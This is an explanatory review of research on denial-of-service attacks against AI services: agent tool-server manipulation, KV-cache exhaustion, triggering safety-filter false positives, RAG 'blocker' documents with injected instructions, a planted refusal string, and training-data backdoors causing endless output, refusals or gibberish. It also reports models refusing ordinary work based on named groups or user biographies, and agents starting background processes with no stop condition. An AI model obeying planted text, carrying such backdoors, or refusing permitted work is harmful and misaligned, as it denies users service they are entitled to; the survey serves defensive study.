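An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools can make the agent take extra steps. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), Zhou and colleagues changed only the text that a tool server showed to the agent, which led the agent to make a long series of wordy calls before it received its result. Across six models, tasks grew to more than 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much. The final answers stayed correct, so the user had no reason to complain. Limiting the length of each answer did not help, because every step stayed within the limit. The researchers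 also measured energy and processor memory, which is only possible on machines they control, so those figures do not describe a commercial service.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes related attacks. LeechHijack slips extra work into an agent's loop, so the agent does the attacker's computing at its owner's expense while its output looks normal. CORBA spreads a self-copying prompt through a group of agents, which then keep prompting one another. Even without an attacker, agents that operate a computer sometimes waste resources by starting background processes with no condition for stopping.

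### Whether other users have to wait

An expensive request harms whoever pays for it. It denies service to other people only if they have to wait longer or get nothing, and many papers have assumed that this happens without measuring it. Wang and colleagues measured it on a server that ran an open model of 8 billion parameters with the serving program vLLM, on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Between half and three-quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that drives a model into repeating itself. Ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token, and each later token took about 7% longer, or 5 milliseconds.

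The reason is continuous batching. Older systems processed requests in fixed batches, and nobody in the next batch could start until the longest answer in the current one had finished. Under continuous batching a long answer holds one place and the other places keep turning over. If the batch has B places, an attack request adds on average no more than

(time to read the attacker's prompt) / B

to another user's wait. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, that comes to 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's answer does not appear in the formula.

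The formula holds only if there is memory to spare and the load stays below 1 − 1/B of capacity, which is about 94% for 16 places. An attacker can break the second condition even with infrequent requests. If he sends one every 25 seconds and each takes 400 seconds to answer, he will on average hold all 16 places. Operators usually allow far more places, often hundreds, and then memory tends to run out first.

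Miao and colleagues measured a milder effect than the danger to whole services they describe. They sent 20 requests a minute to a local vLLM server, and one in ten carried the Chatter prefix. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4. The time to first token rose from 22 milliseconds to 40, which no user would notice. Generation speed fell from about 80 tokens per second to below 60, and some users might notice that. The share of the KV cache in use rose from 0.1% to 17.3%. If it grew in proportion to the number of Chatter requests, about twelve a minute would fill the cache.

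In the ThinkTrap experiments, Li and colleagues brought services down with ten requests a minute, which seems to show the opposite, but one of their servers was very weak. It ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four gaming graphics cards of a type first sold in 2018, using a general-purpose software library. It slowed badly even when they limited every answer to 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to at most 43 tokens per second, so a few ordinary users might have overloaded it too.

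Their other server is better evidence. It had eight data-centre processors with 64 gigabytes each and ran a model of 70 billion parameters. It failed after several tens of attack prompts, even with a detector for repetitive output switched on. Running out of memory is a likely cause. The model's weights take up roughly 140 of the 512 gigabytes. At the 328 kilobytes of cache per token calculated earlier, the remaining memory holds about 1.1 million tokens, or about 35 answers of 32,768 tokens, the limit on the weaker server.

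### Filling the memory

An attacker who wants to make other users wait would therefore target the KV cache. Wang and colleagues' attack, "Fill and Squeeze", depends on how vLLM's scheduler, which decides which requests run, behaves when memory is short.

The attacker first sends requests that produce answers several thousand tokens long, until the cache is nearly full. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, the scheduler admits nothing, even when a smaller request behind it would fit. Everyone in the queue then waits until a running answer finishes and releases its memory, which engineers call head-of-line blocking.

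Running answers also keep growing, so memory can run out before they finish. The scheduler then evicts the request it admitted most recently, discards its cache and puts it back at the front of the queue. When the evicted request resumes, the server has to reprocess the question and everything the model had already written. For a request of L tokens this work can grow with L², although serving programs have ways of reducing it. The attacker needs only a few more tokens to fill the memory again, so he can switch to short requests of about 500 output tokens and force repeated evictions.

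To time this, the attacker has to know how full the memory is, which he can estimate from how fast his own answers arrive. The processor has to read the whole cache at every step, so tokens arrive more slowly as the cache fills. A small program, trained on a rented copy of the same model and hardware, sorted memory use into ten levels with 87% accuracy. The researchers also tested it on a company's live service, without attacking. It was right 77% of the time with one server and 68% when requests alternated between two. The scheduler may evict the attacker's own requests if he sends too many, so the program pauses whenever memory is already full.

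The results below are average times to first token for ordinary users, in seconds, with the attacker's cost per run in brackets. ExtendAttack is an earlier attack that disguises part of a question so that a reasoning model decodes it piece by piece. Fill and Squeeze can use either plain prompts or ExtendAttack's.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
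|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 ($0.80) | 0.85 ($0.92) | 11.05 ($0.75) | 35.95 ($0.42) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 ($0.71) | 10.55 ($0.68) | 97.83 ($0.67) | 104.50 ($0.46) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 ($1.06) | 13.29 ($0.85) | 5.31 ($0.95) | 16.08 ($0.86) |

On Gemma, the average wait with plain prompts grew more than 700-fold, to over a minute and a half. On Qwen, the slowest-served 1% of users waited more than six minutes. The dollar amounts assume low prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At $4 and $20, the cheapest run would cost about $3 to $6, which is still very little for making a server unusable.

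Both stages of the attack contribute to the delay. In a separate test on Qwen, the average wait was 12.1 seconds under the full attack and 3.6 seconds with the long requests alone. The short requests alone had no effect because they never filled the memory.

These figures also qualify the claim that long answers do no harm by themselves. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are not designed around memory use, but in several cases they still filled the memory and made users wait for seconds. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. The Engorgio prompts, however, barely changed the wait on any of the three models.

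The choice of serving program matters as well. SGLang, another widely used program, reserves cache space for up to 4,096 future tokens for every request it admits. On a server whose cache holds 305,000 tokens (about 100 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model), 75 requests could block the queue before they had written anything. Long answers alone were enough to cause long delays under SGLang. Gemma's users waited 201 seconds on average during the Engorgio attack, 267 during LoopLLM and 212 during Fill and Squeeze.

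Larger systems are harder to attack. When the researchers spread the model over eight graphics processors, an attack of the same strength no longer worked. It also failed against Llama 3.1, which they ran with a maximum of 8,192 tokens for question and answer together. With realistic traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the memory. All the attacks ran on the researchers' own machines. A large commercial service has many more processors and usually limits each customer's use, so the delays in the table are a poor guide to what would happen there.

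### What researchers have measured so far

Zhang and colleagues sort these attacks by their effect on the model's output. In "overthinking", the model stays on the task but writes far more than is useful, as with OverThink's decoys. In "unbounded drift", it loses track of the task or becomes unable to stop, and falls into loops, as with LoopLLM. A program can spot repeated phrases fairly easily, but excessive reasoning that stays relevant is harder to detect because it looks like careful work.

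According to the survey, most studies use text models, especially a small set of open ones, and many of the attacks need the model's weights. The papers are hard to compare because they report different measures. The survey proposes judging an attack by the model's output, the load on the hardware and the effect on the service together. By that standard, a 31-fold increase in answer length is an incomplete result because it measures only the output. The Chatter experiment, where the extra wait was 18 milliseconds, illustrates why the effect on the service should be measured too.

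Liu and colleagues estimated by simulation that if a tenth of requests came from ReasoningBomb and answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, the attack would take 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halve what was left for ordinary users. That share implies that each attack request uses about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. In the main tests, answers to attack requests were only six to seven times as long as ordinary answers, so the simulation probably used shorter ordinary requests or more computing time per token in long answers. If each attack request used 6.5 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, the attack's share would be about 42%.

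Nobody has tried these attacks at full strength on a commercial service, because real users would suffer. Li and colleagues sent commercial models only a limited number of queries, and in October 2025 they warned the providers of all the models they had tested.

Agents are the least understood case. Zhang and colleagues found few studies on the resources each part of an agent system uses, and almost none on the memory agents keep between tasks. Resource use can build up through tool calls, stored notes and messages between agents, and an operator who checks only the final answer may not notice.

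## Making a service refuse or fail without overloading it

An attacker can make a service refuse requests or fail, even when its processors have spare capacity, through its safety filter, the documents it looks up or the data used to train its model.

### Setting off the safety filter

A safety filter makes a false negative when it passes a harmful request and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Attackers usually look for false negatives because they want forbidden output. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) looked for false positives instead.

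The attacker adds a short text to another user's requests. Many programs wrap a user's question in a template, a fixed text kept in a settings file, before sending it to the model, so changing the template changes every request that user sends. The attacker might change it through a flaw in the program, or publish a useful-looking template and wait for people to adopt it. When the victim types an ordinary question, the filter checks it together with the added text, and the service refuses.

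A search program finds the text by starting from an openly harmful sentence that the filter already blocks. It swaps and deletes words, keeping the versions that still make the filter block a set of harmless requests. The scoring penalises length and resemblance to the original, so the text gets shorter and stops looking dangerous to a human reader but still triggers the filter. If the attacker has the filter's weights, the program uses gradients to choose swaps. Otherwise it tries random changes and checks for refusals.

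Llama Guard 3, an open filter model from Meta, blocked 97.4% of harmless requests when a text of about 30 characters, with no special characters, was added to the end of each one. The attack worked better on short questions than on long ones. Newer versions of the filter were more vulnerable. When the text was inserted at a random place in the request, the first Llama Guard blocked 53.5% of requests, the second 79.6% and the third 83.5%.

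Without access to the weights, the search still made Llama Guard 3 block about 85% of requests, but it made GPT-3.5 refuse only 52.7% and GPT-4o only 15.5%. Texts developed on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse 0.7% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons, but this is doubtful, since GPT-4o does not write out long reasoning before it answers. The GPT tests also measured refusals by the chat model itself, so they are weak evidence about a separate filter that a company puts in front of its model.

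Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, one by randomly altering the request before the filter reads it and the other by adding protective text to it. With either defence, however, the filter caught fewer than 30% of truly harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Inspecting the template avoids this loss of accuracy, but the victim may not think of it, since someone who is refused repeatedly may well blame the service.

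### One document that blocks an answer

Changing a victim's template requires access to the victim's software, but many AI services read text that strangers can write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and has the model answer from them. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) applied the idea of turning a system's safeguards against its users to RAG.

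*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), the most detailed study of planted documents, tested whether one added "blocker" document could stop a system from answering a question even though the other four documents it fetched were genuine. A business owner might use such a document to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. A refusal also attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because it contains no claim to check.

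The blocker document has two parts. The first is a copy of the target question, which gets the document fetched. In tests, this worked more than 97% of the time, and the document was never fetched for any other question. The second is a string of 50 tokens that makes the model refuse to answer. To find this string, a program tries 32 random replacements for one token at a time, asks the system the question with each version in place, and keeps the version whose answer is closest to a chosen refusal, such as saying that the documents lack the information. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses.

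Shafran and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of blocker. One was a direct instruction to ignore the other documents and decline, and the other was a passage that GPT-4 wrote to make the answer seem unavailable. The table gives the share of questions that each system answered without the blocker but not with it. It covers one setting, in which the questions and web pages came from the Bing search engine and the blocker was meant to make the system refuse for lack of information.

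| Model | Searched-for text | Direct instruction | Passage by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65% | 75% | 42% |
| Llama-2-13B | 56% | 79% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 56% | 32% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 68% | 27% |
| Vicuna-13B | 41% | 71% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 68% | 25% |

The direct instruction did best here, and it takes almost no effort to write. But when the aim was a safety refusal, the text found by search did better on five of the six models. Its success rate ranged from 28% to 73% across all settings.

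On a live service, the search took an average of 160 rounds to block one question. With 32 versions of the document per round, that is about 5,000 queries and 5,000 document edits, which an operator would have a good chance of noticing. The attacker could search on a copy of the system instead, but blockers made for one small model worked on another at most 19% of the time, and on larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, at most 13% of the time. A search run directly against three commercial models blocked three out of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but these figures are very rough because each model was tested on only ten questions. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

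Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on a published trustworthiness benchmark and was also the easiest model to block. This makes sense, because a model that readily declines doubtful requests gives an attacker more chances to trigger a refusal, but Shafran and colleagues could compare only three models on that benchmark.

### Defences against blocker documents

One test for unnatural text is perplexity, which measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. It is low for ordinary prose and high for jumbled words. The blockers constructed by search averaged 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents, so a filter can easily separate the two. The filter would miss a direct instruction, because that is written in normal English.

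Rewording the question before the system processes it cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. Depending on the model, however, it also made the systems fail on 5% to 14% of questions that they had answered in the original wording. When asked to reword a question about why people celebrate the Holi festival "in hindi", GPT-4 translated the question into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B then explained Passover. Rewording every stored document also defeated most blockers, but few operators would accept the cost.

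The blocker document works less often when the system retrieves more documents, but the drop varies by model. Going from three documents to ten reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

Two further defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to ignore instructions inside documents. StruQ made direct instructions much less effective on two of three models, but attack text found by search often became more effective. SecAlign held the success rate of the text found by search to between 5% and 20%, though these tests used only 20 questions. Shafran and colleagues warn that such training may also make a model ignore its own user's instructions.

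*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies a later type of attack that causes "soft failures", in which a planted document spoils the answer without making the system openly refuse. Counting refusals would not reveal these failures.

### Text planted to stop an assistant

People have already stopped an assistant outside the laboratory by planting text that triggers a feature meant for testing. Anthropic documented a fixed string that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could check how their software handles refusals. Frichette pointed out on the security site Hacking the Cloud that anyone who got the string into a model's input could also force a refusal. If the software resends the whole conversation, including the string, with each message, the refusals continue until somebody clears the history.

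clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes an automated agent whose scheduled sessions died whenever it fetched a particular Wikipedia talk page. Someone had put the string there with a comment about testing a "killswitch". The sessions stopped without an error message, as they might after a timeout or a programming mistake, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The first clue was a series of usage-policy violations in the logs. The story rests on clawtom's word alone, but it fits what Frichette describes, and the attack took nothing more than the ability to edit a wiki page.

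The same string can also stop Claude from answering questions about a website. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr reports adding it to every page of a personal blog out of frustration with machine-written spam. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page there, it paused the chat. Site owners may reasonably keep a chatbot away from their own pages. A reader asked whether the string would also stop Claude from working on a software project, and Aphyr thought it would.

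The string probably no longer works. zabuqasem's *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* describes the behaviour as patched and marks the technique as deprecated. Any service that reserves a string to force a refusal has the same weakness if it also accepts that string from documents.

### Teaching a spam filter to reject real mail

The attacks so far leave the model as it was, so removing the planted text restores the service. Poisoned training changes the model itself. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, the 2008 work that NIST cites as an early case, the target was SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from mail its users had labelled. For each word w, it computes a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

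score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word w. The filter combines the scores of a message's most informative words and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

The attacker sends mail stuffed with words from legitimate messages. The victim correctly labels it as spam, and training the filter on it raises those words' spam scores. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 5 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones has a score of 0.1. After 100 attack messages that contain the word, its score is about 0.7. A more common word, found in 50 spam messages and 450 legitimate ones, also starts at 0.1 but rises only to 0.25. Rare words, such as the names of clients and projects, therefore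 shift most, and they are often the words that mark a message as genuine.

Nelson and colleagues put about 90,000 words from online discussion groups into each attack message. When 101 of these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the spam filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. When attack messages were 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail combined.

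A focused version of the attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its label for 60% of the 20 target messages.

The researchers then trained a small filter with and without each training message, and rejected any message that made the filter markedly worse. This caught all of the large dictionary-style attack messages and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because a message aimed at one future email does not visibly worsen how the filter handles existing mail.

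### Backdoors for endless output, refusals and gibberish

An attacker can poison a language model so that its answers are ruined only when a trigger appears, which makes the damage harder to find than in a spam filter. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models to keep writing without end. The seven models they tested had averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens when simply asked for very long answers. They traced this limit to the longest answers in each model's fine-tuning data (the smaller set of examples used for further training).

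Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on nine normal examples and one long, repetitive one, for less than a dollar. When asked to repeat a word, the resulting model produced an average of 16,384 tokens, the maximum, compared with 489 for a model fine-tuned on ten normal examples. Its answers to ordinary questions stayed the same in length and quality.

An attacker who publishes a model, and so controls its whole training, can use a hidden trigger instead. Gao and colleagues removed the end-of-text marker from the poisoned examples and trained on

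loss = λ × (average log-probability of the end-of-text marker) + ordinary training loss

Training reduces the loss, so the first term pushes the model away from stopping, and λ sets the strength of that push. With λ at 0.001, a small Llama model wrote about 130 tokens when the trigger appeared, no more than usual. At 0.01 it wrote about 13,600, and at 0.1 and above it reached the length limit. The method also worked on coding agents. With 1% of their training examples poisoned, they responded to the trigger every time by writing a program that never finishes.

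An attacker needs even less to plant refusals in a model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmless requests paired with apologies, and it then refused 57.4% of harmless requests. After fine-tuning on twenty examples with a polite, ordinary-looking trigger sentence, it refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained the sentence. GPT-4o refused far less often, at 2.3% and 12.5% respectively. A later section covers refusals planted against one group.

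In the earlier experiments, the attacker controlled the fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text gathered across the web. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each consisted of the opening of a real document, a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

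The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, with a rise of 50 meaning visible damage. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

Surprisingly, the number of poisoned documents needed did not grow with the size of the model. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If the share had been what mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. The number also mattered far more than the share in further tests, in which the researchers used poisoning to make models switch from English to German and added poisoned examples during fine-tuning.

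### What 250 documents would do to a deployed model

Companies go on training a model after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives that. Developers usually fine-tune on example conversations and then on people's preferences between answers. Evidence from other work is mixed:

- *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which introduced the gibberish attack, found that it survived both steps when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it persisted even at 0.001%. Souly and colleagues caution that those models had at most 7 billion parameters, and that the large ones saw less data than a realistic training run would use.
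- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training switched off a backdoor in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The attacker had planted that backdoor during fine-tuning.
- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a harmful command instead of gibberish, in 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a model of 4 billion parameters, success with an ordinary-looking trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples and 92.7% at the end of all further training. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 13.1% and 10.5%. The measure is generous, because it gives the model 32 attempts at each task.

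Whether a planted behaviour survives seems to depend on the behaviour itself, its trigger and the stage of training, so the 250-document result doesn't show what would happen in a commercial chatbot. In tests on Pythia, an open family of models, further clean training slowly weakened the planted language switch. Leading models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant at that size. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and subtler behaviours may need more examples.

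The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set and past its filters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which suggests that an attacker could reach the data, but they did not test this route.

A backdoor that survives does nothing until its trigger appears in the input, and ordinary users would never type a rare string by chance. To deny them service, the attacker must still get the trigger into the model's input, for instance through a web page or a shared template. The gibberish attack therefore supplements planted documents more than it replaces them.

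### Letting the request through or refusing it

When a check is blocked or stalls, the operator can have the service fail open, which lets the request through, or fail closed, which refuses it. False positives are harder to handle because the filter returns a wrong verdict rather than none, so failing open doesn't help unless the operator is willing to overrule the filter.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack on safety filters that are themselves language models, using text that makes them reason at great length. The attack increased the delay by up to 148 times, which would turn a half-second check into a 74-second one. The texts read as normal language and worked on eight filter models, and the simple remedies tested were not enough. Where several agents share one filter, the delay spreads to all of them. An attacker can thus force a service to either turn away everyone behind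 the filter (failing closed) or run without it (failing open).

The costs can be compared roughly. Let p be the share of unchecked requests that are harmful, H the damage from letting a harmful one through and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Per request, failing open costs p × H on average and failing closed costs (1 − p) × R, so refusing is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × R

If one request in a thousand is harmful, refusing them all is worthwhile only when answering the harmful one does more than 999 times the damage of a needless refusal. Damage that large is unlikely from a chatbot that suggests recipes but quite possible from an agent that can move money.

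An attacker who knows that the service fails open can raise p, the share of unchecked requests that are harmful, by stalling the filter and sending harmful requests while it is down. If one unchecked request in ten is harmful, refusing is better when answering a harmful request does more than nine times the damage of a needless refusal. An operator who sets the policy from normal traffic will therefore tend to underestimate the danger of failing open.

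Olejnik gives the example of a company that uses a model to review design documents or source code. Someone hides a refusal-forcing string in a comment or a pasted log, and the model call may end before any check runs. If the company's software fails open, treating the absence of findings as a pass, the author of bad code can use the string to avoid review. If it treats the missing review as a failure, anyone who can add text to a colleague's document can hold up that colleague's work.

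Some operators will prefer to set doubtful cases aside for a person to review. SpamBayes had an "unsure" category for this, but Nelson and colleagues judged an unsure label on legitimate mail nearly as harmful as a spam label, because the user has to go through that mail and the filter saves little time. They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds automatically after an attack. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but with 1% of the training mail poisoned, almost all the spam was labelled unsure, and the user had to sort it by hand.

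## Using a model's existing bias to shut out a group

Many models already serve some groups worse than others, and an attacker can exploit that without planting anything in the model. The attacker might steer a group's requests into a context where the model tends to refuse, or trigger closer screening by a safety system that tends to mistake the group's ordinary speech for abuse.

The attacker's effect depends on how much the model's refusal rate already differs between contexts. Suppose a model refuses 45% of requests in one context and 1% in all others, and the attacker pushes half of a group's requests into the first context. The group's refusal rate then rises by 0.5 × (45 − 1) = 22 percentage points. If the contexts differed by only 5 points, the same effort would raise the rate by 2.5 points, which the group might never notice.

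### Refusals that depend on the group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how refusals vary with the group a request names. They took 800 hateful requests from a public dataset, replaced the target in each with 41 different groups in turn, and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and Mexicans were always among the three most refused nationalities. Gemini and Llama also refused more often to attack transgender people than men or women. The models refused least often when the target was Taoists, Americans, Canadians or the French. Counting Gemini's two safety settings separately, Khorramrouz and Levy made 16 comparisons across gender, religion, nationality and sexual orientation, and 15 showed differences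 too large to put down to chance. They ran each request only once, and all three models are now old.

These refusals protect the groups, because the requests attacked them. But the refusals could also harm members of those groups if the model reacts more to the group's name than to what the user wants. A Muslim user who pastes in an abusive message and asks for help with a complaint sends the model much of the same text an abuser would. Khorramrouz and Levy argue that models should judge a request by its content and intent rather than by the group's name, but they did not test requests from members of the groups.

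Other researchers have varied the description of the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM targeted underperformance disproportionately impacts vulnerable users*, put a short biography of the user before harmless test questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated user from abroad with weak English, and 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were the same, so the difference comes from the biography. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT doesn't trust Chargers fans*, found that even a user's favourite American football team changed how often GPT-3.5 refused.

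### Moderation systems that misread a dialect

The best-known measurement of dialect bias comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019). They trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came from the labels, and people labelled fewer of the African American English tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

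Newer language models make a related mistake. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested five models on harmless sentences in which LGBTQ people use slurs about themselves. The models often flagged the sentences as harmful, and did worst when the text showed that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets.

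Both results concern classifiers that label what people write. A writer whose text is wrongly flagged can have a post removed, be refused an answer or lose an account, depending on how the service responds to flags.

### DeepSeek and groups that China disfavours

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a bias that affects ordinary technical help. CrowdStrike tested the open DeepSeek-R1 model without any filters that DeepSeek may add in its own app. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a bank or a company in Taiwan, and sent each request five times.

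When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write the code 45% of the time. Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then refused in a single sentence. Because the test had no outside filter, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals come from the model's weights. The Washington Post had reported early results in September 2025. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes that report at length, gives a refusal rate of 61% for the Islamic State, but Western models also refuse requests for that group.

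The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for these groups is weaker. When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of its answers had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. But according to the report that Slashdot quotes, the rate was 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group mentioned. If these figures come from the same tests, mentioning Tibet accounts for only about four of the eight percentage points.

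Each description produced 250 answers, so the difference between two descriptions has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, about six would show a statistically significant difference by chance. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Chance is a less likely explanation for these results because the Chinese government regards all three as sensitive.

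gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the finding about insecure code and could not. In that attempt, the grading program judged 85% of the code insecure even when the request mentioned no group, which left little room for a further rise. gersonkroiz allows that the method may be at fault. The post does not cover refusals, so the 45% figure stands unchallenged but also unconfirmed.

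CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the differences in code security, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have led it to associate these groups with bad things in general and, as a side effect, to write careless code. The September report that Slashdot quotes also listed deliberate sabotage under government orders and poor training examples from regions such as Tibet as possible explanations. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

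Research on DeepSeek's political answers is mixed on where the behaviour comes from. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports an internal feature tied to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, another Chinese model, which is consistent with the behaviour being in the weights. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, while those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon may use different settings or run an altered version of the model. Neither study tested requests for code.

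No outsider made DeepSeek-R1 refuse requests involving Falun Gong, so in the terms used earlier, the refusals are an accident or a policy. They become an attack only if someone else exploits them.

### Steering a group's requests towards refusal

CrowdStrike's researchers described the customer in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A few irrelevant words there made the model refuse a routine programming task almost half the time. An attacker could try to cause the same refusals for other people.

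An attacker would first send a model the same harmless tasks with different surrounding text, to learn which subjects make it refuse. He would then need a place where text on such a subject reaches one group and few others, such as a website that the group's assistants consult or a prompt template that its members share. An assistant that reads this text along with a member's question becomes more likely to refuse.

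The blocker documents described earlier contain strange strings or direct commands. Here the added text could be a normal paragraph about a sensitive subject, which would not trigger a filter for improbable text or hidden instructions. However, the attack is less reliable. At a refusal rate of 45%, a user who tries again has a fair chance of getting an answer. If each attempt were independent, only 20% of users would be refused twice in a row and 9% three times. Refusals probably cluster on particular tasks, though, so some users would be refused every time. Software that calls the model automatically may not retry at all.

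Harassment could have the same effect without any planning. If a model is quicker to refuse hateful text about Muslims than about Taoists, it may decline to summarise abusive messages sent to a Muslim user, even though it would summarise similar messages sent to a Taoist.

This attack is still theoretical. The experiments show that context changes refusal rates, but CrowdStrike's researchers controlled the system prompt themselves. An outside attacker would have to find a way to get the text into the chosen group's requests. The attack also fails if the group can easily switch to a model without the weakness.

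### Reporting people to a biased moderator

Many platforms let users report one another, then use software to decide which reported posts to remove or which accounts to suspend. People already abuse these systems. In December 2021 Meta announced that it had taken down a network in Vietnam whose members submitted hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false complaints to get activists and government critics removed from Facebook.

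False reports can work against anyone, but they work better against people whose speech the software misreads. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts by group A and 10% of those by group B, and suspends an account after one flag. If attackers report n harmless posts by each person, the chance that a person loses the account is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the error rate for the group.

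| Posts reported per person | Group A suspended (e = 5%) | Group B suspended (e = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

The bias makes the largest relative difference when there are few reports. With many reports, the attackers catch most of both groups, and they can pick their victims by choosing whom to report. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely for posts by the same person. Someone who writes in a dialect that the software misclassifies may be flagged repeatedly, while someone who writes more formally is never flagged.

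If the platform also trains its software on the reports, the software learns to misjudge the group, and the attack becomes data poisoning.

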